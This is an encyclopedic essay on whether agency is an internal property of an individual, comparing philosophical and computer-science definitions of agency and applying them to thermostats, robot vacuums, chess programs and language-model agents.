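# Agency as an internal property of an individual, and whether machines have it

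## What it means to place agency inside an individual

Agency is the capacity to act rather than merely undergo movement or change, and an agent is an entity that has it. Someone who jumps off a wall exercises agency, but someone blown off it by the wind does not, although both may fall along the same path. Philosophers, biologists, psychologists and computer scientists all use the concept but disagree about what it requires. Philosophers have mostly taken deliberate human action as their model, and Pacherie observes in *Agency* (2026) that this makes it hard to give a positive account of simpler forms of agency.

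The disagreement becomes practical with machines. Suppose a traveller asks software to find and book a direct flight to Lisbon on Friday. The software is a language-model agent, which is a language model (a neural network trained to continue text) that runs in a loop with tools, memory and a task. It searches the airlines' sites, compares fares, fills in the passenger form and pays. Did the software act, or did the traveller merely use it, as she might use a telephone? Two people can agree on every step of the booking and still give different answers. The software acted if an agent is anything that takes in information and changes its surroundings in pursuit of a goal, but it probably did not if an agent must have its own desires or keep itself in existence by what it does.

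Experts are divided in much the same way. *Interrogating artificial agency* (Wong, 2024) sorts the literature on whether artificial systems can act into sceptics and believers. At a symposium in May 2026, which Facal (2026) summarises in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi argued that language models are not agents in any meaningful sense, because they lack beliefs, desires and intentions. The ethicist Dominic Martin required only some representation of the world, some goals or preferences, and a capacity to act on them, and he suggested that the threshold may be lower than people assume. Much of their disagreement is about what counts as an agent, though part of it is about the machines themselves.

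### Point notions and network notions

Hattiangadi and Martin, too, looked for agency in the software itself. Marcin Rabiza (2022), in *Point and Network Notions of Artificial Intelligence Agency*, called accounts of this kind point notions of agency. They treat agency as a trait of an individual actor and explain it by that actor's internal functional organisation, which is what the parts of a system do for one another and for the whole, whatever they are made of. A heart and a mechanical pump, for example, can fill the same role in a body. An account on which a court could make something an agent by decree would attach agency to an individual, but it would not be a point notion, because nothing inside the individual would explain that agency.

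Rabiza considers such definitions too numerous to list and gives a sample of the attributes they use. *Defining Agency* (2009), by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, contributes individuality, normativity (a system's activity can succeed or fail by the system's own standard) and "interactional asymmetry" (being a source of activity and not only a recipient of it). Rabiza takes goal-oriented activity that helps to maintain the agent from Moreno and Etxeberria, and intentionality and forethought from the psychologist Albert Bandura. He cites Moreno and Etxeberria, Bandura and the philosopher Nick Bostrom together for adaptive regulation, self-reactiveness and self-reflectiveness. He cites Chambon and colleagues and Legaspi and colleagues for the first-person sense of agency, the feeling of being the author of what happens. His most recent example is a set of four criteria by the philosopher Danielle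 Swanepoel, including deliberative self-reflection. The sample is very mixed. A single cell might maintain itself by its own activity, but requiring forethought excludes most animals.

On a network notion, by contrast, agency is an attribute of the relations among many actors, human or not. Rabiza connects this view with actor-network theory, the sociological approach of Bruno Latour, and with new materialism, a philosophical movement that includes Karen Barad, who holds that relations come before the things they relate. On this view, the traveller, the software, the engineers who trained the model and the airline's payment system jointly produce the booking to Lisbon, and no one can isolate the software's share. Rabiza conjectures that people more readily attribute agency to a machine alone when they cannot inspect its workings.

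Two years later, Swanepoel and Corks (2024) took up the term in *Artificial Intelligence and Agency*. They repeat Rabiza's division, call the network approach interesting, and set it aside. They describe point notions as a search for the traits that constitute agency or serve as its hallmarks. This is a little looser than Rabiza's wording, since a hallmark need not concern how a thing works inside. They propose their own hallmark, the ability to break a tie between equally good options by willing some consideration to be one's reason. The AI systems they examined, groups of neural networks that vote on a classification, fail this test because they settle ties by rules, calculation, arbitrary ordering or random numbers.

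The label is recent and hardly anyone else has used it, but the accounts it covers are old and widespread. *Agents Without Agency*, a critique that draws on anthropology and sociology, says the assumption that agency is purely a property of an individual is embedded in decades of AI research. When Barandiaran and his co-authors collected definitions from the robotics and software research of the 1990s, nearly every one began with "a system" that does something. In political theory, as Krause notes in *Agency*, liberal and democratic theorists have most commonly identified agency with intentional choice and control over action.

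### Three claims in the word "internal"

Saying that agency is internal to an individual can mean three things, which writers do not always distinguish. The location claim is that agency belongs to the individual, rather than to a group or a relation. The explanation claim is that the individual has agency because of its functional organisation. The independence claim is that the individual has agency whether or not anyone notices it or finds it useful to talk about it.

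In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2026) base their account of agency on what explains a system's behaviour. They compare a robot vacuum cleaner with a particle of dust that drafts blow around the same room. The two might follow the same path, but the vacuum cleaner's path depends on parts that detect dust, store a map and switch the motor on and off. These parts work together towards a result, and the dust has no such parts. Chai and Railton therefore call the capacities that make up agency a "functional kind", a set of capacities that together let a system pursue a goal over time and across changing circumstances.

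One can hold the location claim without examining a system's internals. In *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024), Dung counts a system as minimally goal-directed if it seeks out or maintains certain states across many situations, and he thinks overt behaviour is enough to show this. He draws on Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a thing's behaviour by ascribing beliefs, desires and rationality to it. Dung still holds the independence claim, arguing that the pattern in the behaviour is objective even if it takes the intentional stance to see it.

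Barandiaran and his co-authors use an argument about individuality to defend the view that agency does not depend on an observer. A table, a pen, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. If agents were individuals only in this sense, each would need an observer to mark it off from its surroundings. That observer is also an agent and would need another observer, and so on without end. Some agents must therefore mark themselves off, as living organisms do by continually rebuilding their own boundaries. The argument leaves open whether other agents could owe their individuality to an observer. A robot might get its boundary from its designers, and the regress would stop there because the designers are organisms that mark themselves off.

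*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) defines agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. This definition places agency in the system, but the paper argues that nobody can determine whether a system has it without first choosing a reference frame. A frame consists of four commitments: where the system's boundary is, which causal variables determine whether the system is the source of its actions, what makes a goal meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation.

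A thermostat switches the heating on below 20 degrees and off above it. One observer says it adapts, because its output changes in response to the room. Another counts only a change in the rule as adaptation, and the thermostat's rule is fixed. If agency requires adaptation, only the first observer can call the thermostat an agent. Both still place any agency in the thermostat itself rather than in a network. Similarly, speed is a property of a train, but it has no value until someone specifies what it is relative to.

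*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) contains a short objection that frame-dependence makes agency a property of perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. Stated this generally, the objection would also rule out speed, which is relative to a frame but objective once the frame is fixed. But physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, and Abel and his co-authors offer nothing comparable for agency. They call the choice of frame arbitrary, leave open which principles should guide it, and describe their argument as philosophical, with a formal proof still to come. The objection has force against their account until someone supplies such principles, because two people with different frames have no way to settle their dispute about the thermostat.

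### What agency is not

Moral agency, the capacity to be answerable for right and wrong, is a stronger notion than agency. A cat that opens a door acts, but nobody holds it morally responsible. Dung treats moral agency as one specific form of agency, in which the agent acts on moral reasons.

Many accounts also separate agency from consciousness, in the sense of subjective experience. None of Dung's criteria mentions experience, so his account allows for a being that is fully an agent and feels nothing. He says that whether such a being could exist is an empirical question. He keeps the concepts apart partly because consciousness is notoriously hard to investigate, and a definition of agency that relied on it would make every question about agency equally hard.

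Dung uses "autonomy" to mean the degree to which a system functions without intentional intervention from outside. His example of autonomy without agency is a robot that selects its movements entirely at random, which nobody steers but which pursues no goals.

To attribute agency to a thing is to treat or describe it as an agent, whether or not it is one. Dung sets such attributions aside because people attribute minds to machines partly based on superficial features such as physical appearance. Swanepoel and Corks similarly argue that treating AI systems "as if" they had intentions, as some recommend, may be useful but does not prove that the intentions exist.

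In law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another, the principal, and whose acts can bind that principal. A human travel agent who books a flight for a client is an agent in both the legal and the philosophical sense, while a traveller who books her own flight is an agent only in the philosophical sense. People have begun to apply the legal sense to software too. *Rise of the KnowMeBots* (2025), a law-journal article, discusses a pathway to "fiduciary AI agents", meaning agents with a duty to serve another's interests.

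Finally, "agent" is a product name. Chai and Railton cite a survey by IBM and the polling firm Morning Consult in which 99% of 1,000 developers of business AI were exploring or developing AI agents. The figure measures interest in a type of software and is not evidence about agency in the philosophical sense. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) concedes that AI researchers apply significantly looser conditions for agency than researchers who study human behaviour do. Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, would prefer AI research to narrow its use of the word and bring it closer to the philosophical use.

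### Three forms of definition

Definitions of agency also differ in form, and the form limits the kind of answer they can give. The most familiar form, a list of necessary and sufficient conditions, gives a yes-or-no answer to whether a system is an agent. Barandiaran and his co-authors begin with such a list: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity. They also criticize many earlier lists for using words such as "perception", "action" and "goal" without explaining them. Defining an agent as "a thing that performs actions", for example, leaves "action" undefined.

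Their remedy is a "generative definition", which describes a mechanism from which the conditions follow. Roughly, an agent is a self-sustaining organisation that adjusts its exchanges with its surroundings according to what it needs to continue. In a living cell, for example, chemical reactions produce one another and the membrane that encloses them, so the cell makes its own boundary, which gives it individuality. The reactions would run down under the wrong conditions, so some conditions are good or bad for the cell, which gives normativity. When the cell regulates what passes through its membrane, it is a source of activity and not only a recipient. Such a definition avoids circularity and gives researchers something to simulate or even synthesise. It is also riskier than a list of conditions, because it includes a theory of how agency arises, which may be wrong or fit only some agents.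 Barandiaran and his co-authors guard against the second risk by claiming that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary.

Some accounts rate agency by degree on several dimensions instead of giving a single verdict. Dung scores a system on five: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (affecting the world without someone else's mediation), planning, and intentionality (acting for reasons). System A has more agency than system B overall only if A scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. If A plans better and B is more autonomous, there is no overall ranking. Chai and Railton similarly use seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning with self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. These profiles carry more information than a yes or no, but they still need a threshold for what counts as an agent at all. Dung sets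 it at minimal goal-directedness, which excludes tables and pocket calculators.

### Nine test cases

A definition is easier to judge when one tries it on the same examples as its rivals. Five of the cases that follow are simple machines or living things:

- A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with a set value and switches the heating on or off.
- A robot vacuum cleaner learns a map of a room by wandering through it, checks the floor for dust from time to time, and turns itself on or off accordingly.
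- A bacterium swims towards sugar by altering how often its flagella, the filaments that propel it, change their direction of rotation, and it needs the sugar to stay alive.
- A spider coordinates eight legs over uneven ground and spins a web that it never had to learn to make.
- A rat learns to press a lever for food, and experimenters can test whether it presses because it expects the food or only from habit.

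An adult human does everything the rat does and can also think about her reasons, reject them and explain herself to others. Hardly anyone denies that she has agency, although Swanepoel and Corks add that human decisions are not always rational. The remaining three cases need some explanation of how the machines work.

Some chess programs learn to choose moves that tend to win through reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. At each step, the system receives information about its situation and chooses an action, then receives a new situation and a number, the reward. Training improves the policy, the rule that leads from situations to actions, so that it earns more reward over time. This is commonly measured by the sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the next reward and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Because the sum includes future rewards,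 training can favour a move that gains nothing now but helps later, such as sacrificing a piece for a winning attack. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to copy, and came up with entirely novel moves, according to Chai and Railton. Researchers conventionally call whatever chooses the actions "the agent", but the name doesn't settle whether it has agency.

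A language model answering one prompt works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. In training, an algorithm compares these probabilities with the actual next token in a very large body of text and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that govern its calculations, to make that token more probable. To write an answer, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. Developers usually train the model further on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning, so that it follows instructions. Chai and Railton stress that the layered structure of these models lets them hold higher-order patterns as well as simple word statistics. They think such patterns can support answers to "what if" questions, though so far only in a rather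 shallow way. The model stops when the answer is complete, and someone has to read the text before it can affect the world.

A language-model agent is the same model inside a larger program. The program gives the model a task and a description of the available tools, such as a web browser or a payment form. When the model produces text in a certain format, the program carries it out as a command and adds the result to the text the model sees next. To book the flight to Lisbon, the model might first produce a search command. The program runs the search and adds the list of fares, the model produces a command to select one, and the loop continues until the ticket is paid for. The model chose the sub-goals, from the search terms to the order of the steps, to meet an end goal that the traveller gave in one sentence. Chai and Railton think the freedom of present AI agents lies mostly in choosing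 such sub-goals.

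## Agents as things that sense and act: the definitions of computer science

The word "agent" was used in computer science before there were language-model agents. In the 1990s, researchers began to build programs and robots that they called agents, and had to explain how these differed from other machines. Most of their definitions start from sensing and acting. These definitions are the least demanding of the point notions, since a system can satisfy them without beliefs, self-reflection or a life to maintain.

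### Why AI researchers took up the word

Oliver Selfridge's paper "Pandemonium" (1958) is often credited with bringing the concept of an agent into AI, but few researchers studied it explicitly before the 1990s. *Agents Without Agency* links its rise to changes in robotics, in research on cooperating programs, and in everyday computer use. Earlier robots such as Shakey planned their movements by symbolic reasoning and needed carefully engineered surroundings. Rodney Brooks, dissatisfied with how such robots performed in real situations, proposed in 1991 to build "autonomous agents" that could cope with changing surroundings without symbolic reasoning.

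Meanwhile, researchers in distributed AI had begun to treat intelligence as something that many programs achieve together. *Software Agents*, an overview of the field, traces software agents back to this research and warns that truly intelligent ones do not yet exist. Then the World Wide Web overwhelmed casual users with information, and researchers proposed software assistants to help them handle it.

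Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, imagined such an assistant. It notices that a conference has accepted its user's paper, consults several databases without being asked, and presents the cheapest and most convenient ways to travel there. This resembles the flight to Lisbon, except that the imagined assistant stops before paying. Wooldridge and Jennings did not claim that such systems would arrive soon, but they quoted a consultancy's forecast that the agent industry would be worth some $3.5 billion by 2000. They worried that with so much interest and no agreed definition, "agent" might become a "noise" term. The computer scientist Carl Hewitt had remarked that the question "what is an agent?" embarrassed their community just as "what is intelligence?" embarrassed AI research as a whole.

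### Ascribing agency and describing it

In 1997, Jeffrey Bradshaw, who wrote a popular introduction to software agents, distinguished two approaches to defining an agent. On the ascriptive approach, agency depends on who is judging, so one person's intelligent agent can be another's dumb agent, or no agent at all. The descriptive approach lists properties that make a thing an agent. Bradshaw thought many agent researchers found the descriptive approach more acceptable, and according to *Agents Without Agency* it became the prominent one. This is probably because engineers can check a program against a list and build in whatever is missing, whereas the ascriptive approach would require them to study the people judging the program.

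In practice the two approaches overlapped. Wooldridge and Jennings gave a list, but they also concluded that an agent is a system whose simplest consistent description requires Dennett's intentional stance, which attributes beliefs and desires to the system. The word "simplest" excludes systems such as a light switch. They report Yoav Shoham's point that one can coherently describe a light switch as a very cooperative agent, which transmits current whenever it believes that we want it to. Shoham objected that this description "does not buy us anything", because we already have a simpler mechanical one.

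### Five definitions, condition by condition

The best-known definition comes from a textbook. For Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an agent is anything that "can be viewed as" perceiving an environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, the parts that produce changes. The phrase "can be viewed as" brings the beholder into what is otherwise a descriptive definition. Roli, in *Intelligent agents*, a set of lecture slides based on the book, puts the idea as a function,

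f : P* → A,

where P* is the set of possible histories of percepts (what the sensors have delivered so far) and A is the set of available actions. A simple cleaning robot in a world of two squares might have the rules "if this square is dirty, suck", "if the left square is clean, move right" and "if the right square is clean, move left". Nothing in the function requires a goal. Russell and Norvig add one when they define a *rational* agent, which does whatever will make it most successful, and they point out that someone must still decide how and when to evaluate its success.

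Pattie Maes of MIT's Media Lab defined autonomous agents as systems that inhabit a complex, dynamic environment, sense and act in it autonomously, and so achieve the goals or tasks their designers had in mind. The roboticist Tim Smithers defined agents without mentioning goals, as systems that initiate and maintain a continuous interaction with their environment as an essential part of their normal functioning. He later complained that researchers used "autonomy" so loosely that they could no longer distinguish autonomous systems from merely self-regulating ones.

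Wooldridge and Jennings separated two notions. Their weak notion has four conditions:

- Autonomy: the system operates without direct intervention by humans or others and has some control over its actions and internal state.
- Social ability: it interacts with other agents, and possibly humans, through some kind of communication language.
- Reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds to changes in good time.
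- Pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals and does more than respond.

Under the strong notion, an agent is also a system that its designers conceive of or build using concepts usually applied to humans, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. One result was the belief-desire-intention architecture, a way of building programs around those three states.

Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, reviewed about a dozen definitions and proposed another. In their definition, an autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time in pursuit of "its own agenda", and thereby affects what it will sense later. They count goals that a designer has put in as the agent's own.

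| Condition | Russell and Norvig | Maes | Smithers | Wooldridge and Jennings (weak notion) | Franklin and Graesser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes in and affects its surroundings | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Pursues goals | – | yes | – | yes | yes |
| Operates without direction | – | yes | initiates interaction | yes | yes |
| Keeps running over time | – | – | yes | – | yes |
| Communicates | – | – | – | yes | – |
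| Affects its own later input | – | – | – | – | yes |

### The thermostat and the chess program

A thermostat and a chess program are both agents under Russell and Norvig's definition. The thermostat senses temperature and works a switch, while the chess program receives a position and produces a move. Roli lists thermostats, along with humans and robots, as examples of agents.

The other definitions give less uniform results. Maes's clearly fits the chess program, which has a goal and an opponent who keeps changing the position. The thermostat's room also changes, but a single temperature reading and a single switch hardly make a complex environment. Still, one can rule the thermostat out only if one can say how much complexity is enough. Smithers's definition fits the thermostat better, because the thermostat's whole function is to interact continuously with the room, while a chess program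 interacts with nothing until someone starts a game.

Under Wooldridge and Jennings's weak notion of agency, the thermostat has reactivity and a little autonomy, but it has no language and only responds to the temperature. The chess program shows more initiative, since it may sacrifice a piece for an attack ten moves later. It has social ability only if sending moves to an opponent counts as communication. If it doesn't count, even the strongest chess program does not meet the definition, regardless of how it chooses its moves.

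Franklin and Graesser acknowledge that their definition counts a thermostat as an agent, and remark that strange things sometimes happen at the extremes. They want to exclude a payroll program, which takes in data and issues payments, because its output does not normally affect what it takes in later and because it runs once and then lies idle until it is called again. A chess program could count as an agent or not, depending on how it is run. If it runs throughout a game, it qualifies, because each move helps to produce the next position it receives. If another program starts it afresh for each of a hundred unrelated chess puzzles, it fails for the same reasons as the payroll program, even though the same trained network chooses the moves.

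Language models raise the same difficulty. When a language-model agent issues a search command, it gets back a list of fares, so its output affects its later input. When a model answers a single prompt, each token it produces joins the text from which it computes the next token, so its output affects its input if that text is its environment. If its environment is the world beyond the screen, its output doesn't affect its input, and the model seems closer to the payroll program. Franklin and Graesser hold that a system is an agent only with respect to some environment, so a robot with only visual sensors is not an agent in the dark.

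### Too many agents, and too many undefined words

Agent researchers themselves have objected that these definitions admit too much. In an earlier survey, *Agent Theories, Architectures, and Languages*, Wooldridge and Jennings considered defining agents by autonomous rational action, meaning that they operate without direct intervention and maximize performance by some measure. They found that a transistor, essentially the simplest electronic switch, would qualify. Similarly, Franklin and Graesser point out that every program meets the textbook definition if the environment is whatever supplies input and receives output, receiving input counts as sensing, and producing output counts as acting.

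A general theory sometimes corrects our first impressions, so a definition isn't refuted just because it counts a thermostat as an agent. It matters more that the thermostat qualifies because "sensing" and "acting" have come to mean little more than input and output. The concept of agency is supposed to separate acting from merely undergoing change, but a thing that merely undergoes change also has inputs and outputs. For example, sunlight warms a stone, and the stone warms the air around it. Anyone who excludes the stone because it has no sensors or effectors must first explain what makes a part a sensor or an effector.

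Barandiaran and colleagues object to definitions that leave "action" undefined, and two of their examples show why this matters. A bird glides on the wind, which supplies most of the energy, and steers with tiny movements of its wings. A person with Parkinson's disease has a tremor, which arises inside the body and uses the body's own energy. Most people would call the gliding an action and the tremor something that happens to the patient, so the source of the energy cannot determine what counts as an action. Franklin and Graesser's definition does not easily exclude the tremor either, because the tremor continues over time and changes what the patient feels next. Only the phrase "in pursuit of its own agenda" could exclude it, and they illustrate "agenda" with evolved drives and designed goals without saying what makes a state of a system one of its goals.

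It is also hard to say which action someone has performed. Wooldridge and Jennings borrow an example from the philosopher John Searle. Pulling a trigger, firing a gun, killing Archduke Ferdinand and starting the First World War all seem valid descriptions of what Gavrilo Princip did in 1914. Tracing causes does not help, because muscles move the arm, neurons activate the muscles, and so on. Wooldridge and Jennings concluded that an analysis based on action seemed unlikely to work.

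Wooldridge and Jennings consider a remedy in the same survey. Shoham had observed that AI researchers often reserve "agent" for "high-level" systems, which use symbolic representations and perhaps reason explicitly. This condition excludes transistors and thermostats. Wooldridge and Jennings rejected it because it also excludes the robots that Brooks built to work without such reasoning, which performed tasks that were impressive by the standards of the time and had helped to make the word "agent" popular.

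### A definition for designers

Computer scientists could reply that they never meant to settle what agency is. Russell and Norvig describe the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not an absolute division of the world into agents and non-agents. In *Intelligent Agents*, Wooldridge calls the weak notion "a useful computational metaphor and abstraction tool". A designer who treats a program as an agent has to ask what information it receives, what it can change and how to measure its success, which are useful questions about a thermostat as well as a robot.

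A broad definition can also serve as a starting point. Franklin and Graesser concede that their class of agents is probably too large to be useful, and they propose narrowing it by adding properties such as learning, mobility or communication, much as mathematicians define a broad class of spaces and then study special kinds. Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) count a small program that monitors incoming email and alerts the user as an agent, but a trivial one, because its decisions are trivial. On this approach, counting a thermostat as an agent is not a problem for the definition, because the thermostat belongs to none of the interesting subclasses.

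The reply works well for engineering, but if the definition is only a tool for analysis, meeting it is no evidence that a system acts in the sense that matters for the traveller's question about the software that booked her flight. Dai (2024) observes in *Beyond Personhood* that machine-learning papers mostly use "agent" as shorthand for what an algorithm does, as in "dialogue agent". The shorthand is harmless until someone treats it as a finding about the machine and asks, for instance, whether the agent is to blame for what it did.

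### Levels of abstraction

In 2004 Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders offered a more exact version of the idea that agency depends on how one views a system. They proposed three criteria for agency. A system is interactive if it responds to a stimulus by changing its state, autonomous if it can also change its state without a stimulus, and adaptable if it can change the rules by which its state changes. One judges all three at a stated level of abstraction, which is a chosen set of observable variables. They wanted a notion of agency, and even of moral agency, that did not depend on whether a machine has mental states.

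Whether the robot vacuum cleaner counts as an agent can depend on the level at which it is observed. Its owner observes where it is, what its sensors could detect there, and how it moves. At this level it is interactive, because it starts its motor when it meets dust, and autonomous, because it leaves its dock in the morning although nothing outside it has changed. It is also adaptable, because the rule that governs its movements appears to have changed. In its first week it drove into the sofa, but now, from the same spot and with the same things in view, it turns aside. The cleaner therefore meets all three criteria and is an agent at the owner's level.

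An engineer observes one more variable, the map in the cleaner's memory. Let q be the cleaner's position and movement, x its sensor readings and m the map. The owner sees a rule of the form

q′ = f(q, x),

where q′ is the next position and movement, and she finds that f is different this week. The engineer sees

(q′, m′) = F(q, m, x).

The map m changes as the cleaner explores, but F, the program the manufacturer installed, stays the same. The owner took a change of state under a fixed rule for a change of rule. The cleaner is therefore not adaptable, and so not an agent, at the engineer's level.

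*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* uses a similar contrast between the user's view and the designer's view to argue against Floridi and Sanders. It considers artificial agents controlled by tables and argues that, at the designer's level, one whose table cannot change differs from a human. It concludes that such a system is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for its behaviour. The conclusion about responsibility may be right, but the contrast with humans needs more support. If fixed physical laws govern the brain, a sufficiently detailed description of a person would also treat everything she has learned as a change of state under a fixed rule, so she too would fail the test of adaptability at that level. Anyone who counts her as an agent and the vacuum cleaner as a mere mechanism must explain why the detailed level is right for the cleaner but not for her.

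A coarse level can create the opposite problem. Suppose an observer records the temperature of a brick but leaves sunlight out of the variables. The brick then warms up with no recorded stimulus and counts as autonomous. The fewer causes an observer includes, the more autonomous and adaptable a thing will seem, so ignorance of how a machine works can make it look like an agent. The criteria must therefore restrict which levels are acceptable. One could choose the level by its purpose. The owner's level is enough for deciding whether to move a chair out of the way, and the engineer's is better for repairs, but these purposes belong to the people who use the descriptions.

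Agency is still located in the vacuum cleaner, since it is the cleaner, not the owner, that meets the criteria. But it is only partly independent of observers. Once someone has fixed the variables, whether the cleaner counts as an agent depends on how it works, and no one's opinion can change that. The cleaner is objectively adaptable relative to the owner's variables, but there is no further fact about whether it is adaptable apart from any choice of variables. Abel and his co-authors defended much the same position two decades later under the name of frame-dependence, and neither version has a rule for choosing between levels.

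### What recent definitions keep

The 1990s lists still shape how researchers define AI agents. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions published between 1995 and 2024 and finds autonomy in all of them. One of the seven, from a 2023 OpenAI white paper, calls a system "agentic" if its actions consistently contribute to goals over an extended period without anyone having specified its behaviour in advance. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel themselves define AI agents as systems capable of increasingly complex and impactful goal-directed action across multiple domains, with limited external control.

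These two definitions still include goals, autonomy and persistence over time. They omit social ability and the explicit requirement that a system's actions affect what it later senses, although any program that runs a model in a loop with tools will meet that requirement. The strong notion has also lost support. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that an agent need not have humanlike mental states, and that a robot can carry out complex activities in a room without having humanlike beliefs about it.

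The newer definitions also add conditions on a system's capability. OpenAI's definition excludes the thermostat, which follows a single rule its maker set in advance, but includes a chess program that has learned its own way of playing. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's phrase "across multiple domains" counts against the chess program, though they treat generality as a matter of degree. These conditions remove the embarrassing cases by requiring better performance, but they do not explain what makes something an action or a goal, so the objection about undefined words still applies.

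Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, combine two older accounts. They take interactivity, autonomy and adaptability from Floridi and Sanders, and add normativity from Barandiaran and colleagues because the first account leaves out goals. They find that systems trained only to sort inputs into categories have interactivity and limited autonomy. Reinforcement learning adds adaptability, and systems built on large models meet all four conditions more fully than either of the other two kinds.

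They argue that large models are adaptable because these systems refine their output through user feedback and continued training, but this case is weaker than it looks. Within a conversation, feedback usually changes only the text the model receives, not its parameters, and the developers carry out any further training. A user who sees only the replies may think the rule has changed, but someone who can see both the text and the parameters will find a fixed rule applied to new input, as the engineer did with the vacuum cleaner.

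The normativity condition is also weaker in the new list. Barandiaran and his co-authors required the standard of success to be the system's own. Wissuchek and Zschech require only that specific goals guide the behaviour, and they acknowledge that users initially set those goals. The traveller's instruction to find a direct flight on Friday is enough to meet their condition, even though the standard for a successful booking is hers.

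## Agents as things that act on beliefs and desires

The computer scientists' definitions leave "action" unexplained. The standard explanation in philosophy is that a movement is an action if the agent's own belief and desire bring it about. Someone reaches for a glass because they want a drink and believe the glass contains water, whereas no belief or desire produces the tremor of the patient with Parkinson's disease. This is a point notion because it defines agency by states inside the individual.

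### The standard theory of action

The theory in its present form goes back to the philosopher Donald Davidson's paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). In 1963, many philosophers were convinced that reasons could not be causes. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a chapter on the history of the dispute, Davidson did more than anyone else to overturn that consensus, and many people now find his view obvious.

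His early and later papers together give three conditions for doing something intentionally:

- The agent has a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind. Desires are the main example, but Davidson also includes moral views, tastes and passing urges.
- The agent believes that what she is doing is an action of that kind.
- The attitude and the belief cause the action in the right way.

Suppose a cook adds sage to a stew. She wants to improve the taste and believes sage will improve it. Davidson treats her desire and belief as premises of an argument: improving the taste is desirable, and adding sage will improve it, so adding sage is desirable. The cook doesn't have to go through this argument in her head, as long as she could have reached the conclusion from what she wants and believes. Her reasons don't have to be good either. If sage ruins the stew, her false belief still explains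 why she added it.

The third condition matters because someone can have a reason for an action and perform it without acting for that reason. The same cook might put in the sage thinking it was parsley, or because someone bumped her hand. She still wants a tastier stew and believes that sage would help, but neither the desire nor the belief explains why the sage went in. Davidson argued that "she did it because she had this reason" is a causal claim, and that anyone who denies this must say what else "because" means.

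An action is intentional only under some descriptions. Davidson's example is a man who flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. The man's wish for light explains why he flipped the switch, but it gives him no reason to alert a prowler. Likewise, Gavrilo Princip performed one action when he pulled the trigger and started the First World War, but it was presumably intentional only when described as pulling the trigger.

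### The climber who lets go

Davidson added "in the right way" to the third condition because a belief and a desire can cause what they give the agent reason to do, but by a strange route. Philosophers call such routes deviant causal chains. In an example by Daniel Bennett, a man tries to shoot someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The philosopher David Armstrong suggested that the events must roughly follow the agent's plan, which in this case was for the bullet to kill the victim. Davidson was unsure whether this repair would work, but he thought the related problem of strange routes inside the agent was insurmountable.

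A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to get rid of the weight and danger, and he knows he could do this by loosening his hold. This belief and desire unnerve him so much that his grip loosens. They gave him a reason to let go and caused him to do so, but he didn't choose to let go or do it intentionally. Requiring that he also *want* to loosen his hold doesn't rule out such cases, because nervousness could produce that desire too, or be how that desire loosens his grip.

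Davidson despaired of saying exactly which causal routes from beliefs and desires to action are the right ones, but he kept the causal theory. A complete answer would amount to a law for when people act, and he argued that there are no strict laws about beliefs and desires. For example, someone may want a result and know how to get it, but fail to put the two together and so do nothing. On his view, our inability to specify these routes is no evidence that actions lack mental causes.

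Bill Brewer points out that the climber's belief and desire are a reason for letting go, but their being a reason plays no part in causing it. They loosen his grip because they upset him, and an equally upsetting thought about something else might have done the same. This seems right about the climber, but it doesn't explain how a state can have an effect *by* being a reason. *On deviant causal chains* denies that we need any general criterion. That may be acceptable for human beings, since most people can tell that the climber did not let go on purpose. It is less satisfactory for unfamiliar systems, which we have no practice in judging.

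### The spider that walks

Harry Frankfurt thought that causal theories are wrong to explain the difference between what an agent does and what merely happens to him by what came before the movement. In *The problem of action*, first published in 1978, he proposed that a movement is an action when the agent is guiding it as it takes place. Guidance does not require constant intervention. A driver coasting downhill may be content with the car's speed and direction and leave the controls alone, but he is guiding the car as long as he is ready to adjust its course. On this account, the climber did not act because he had no such control over his fingers once his nerve went.

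Frankfurt uses the example of a spider to argue against the causal theory. A spider walking along the ground moves its legs. If a boy ties strings to the legs and pulls them in the same pattern, the legs move but the spider does not move them. *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders*, a set of lecture slides, quotes the central premise that the contrast between acting and being moved is the same in spiders as in people. If so, an explanation of the contrast cannot depend on concepts that do not apply to spiders. The standard theory explains it by beliefs and desires that give the agent a reason to act, and spiders do not seem to have these.

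A defender of Davidson can limit the theory to intentional action and accept that spiders act in some simpler way. An entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the spider's walk roughly like this, as a low-level kind of active doing that has a purpose for the spider. This reply saves the theory as an account of one kind of agency, but not as an account of agency in general. It doesn't explain what intentional action has in common with the spider's walk.

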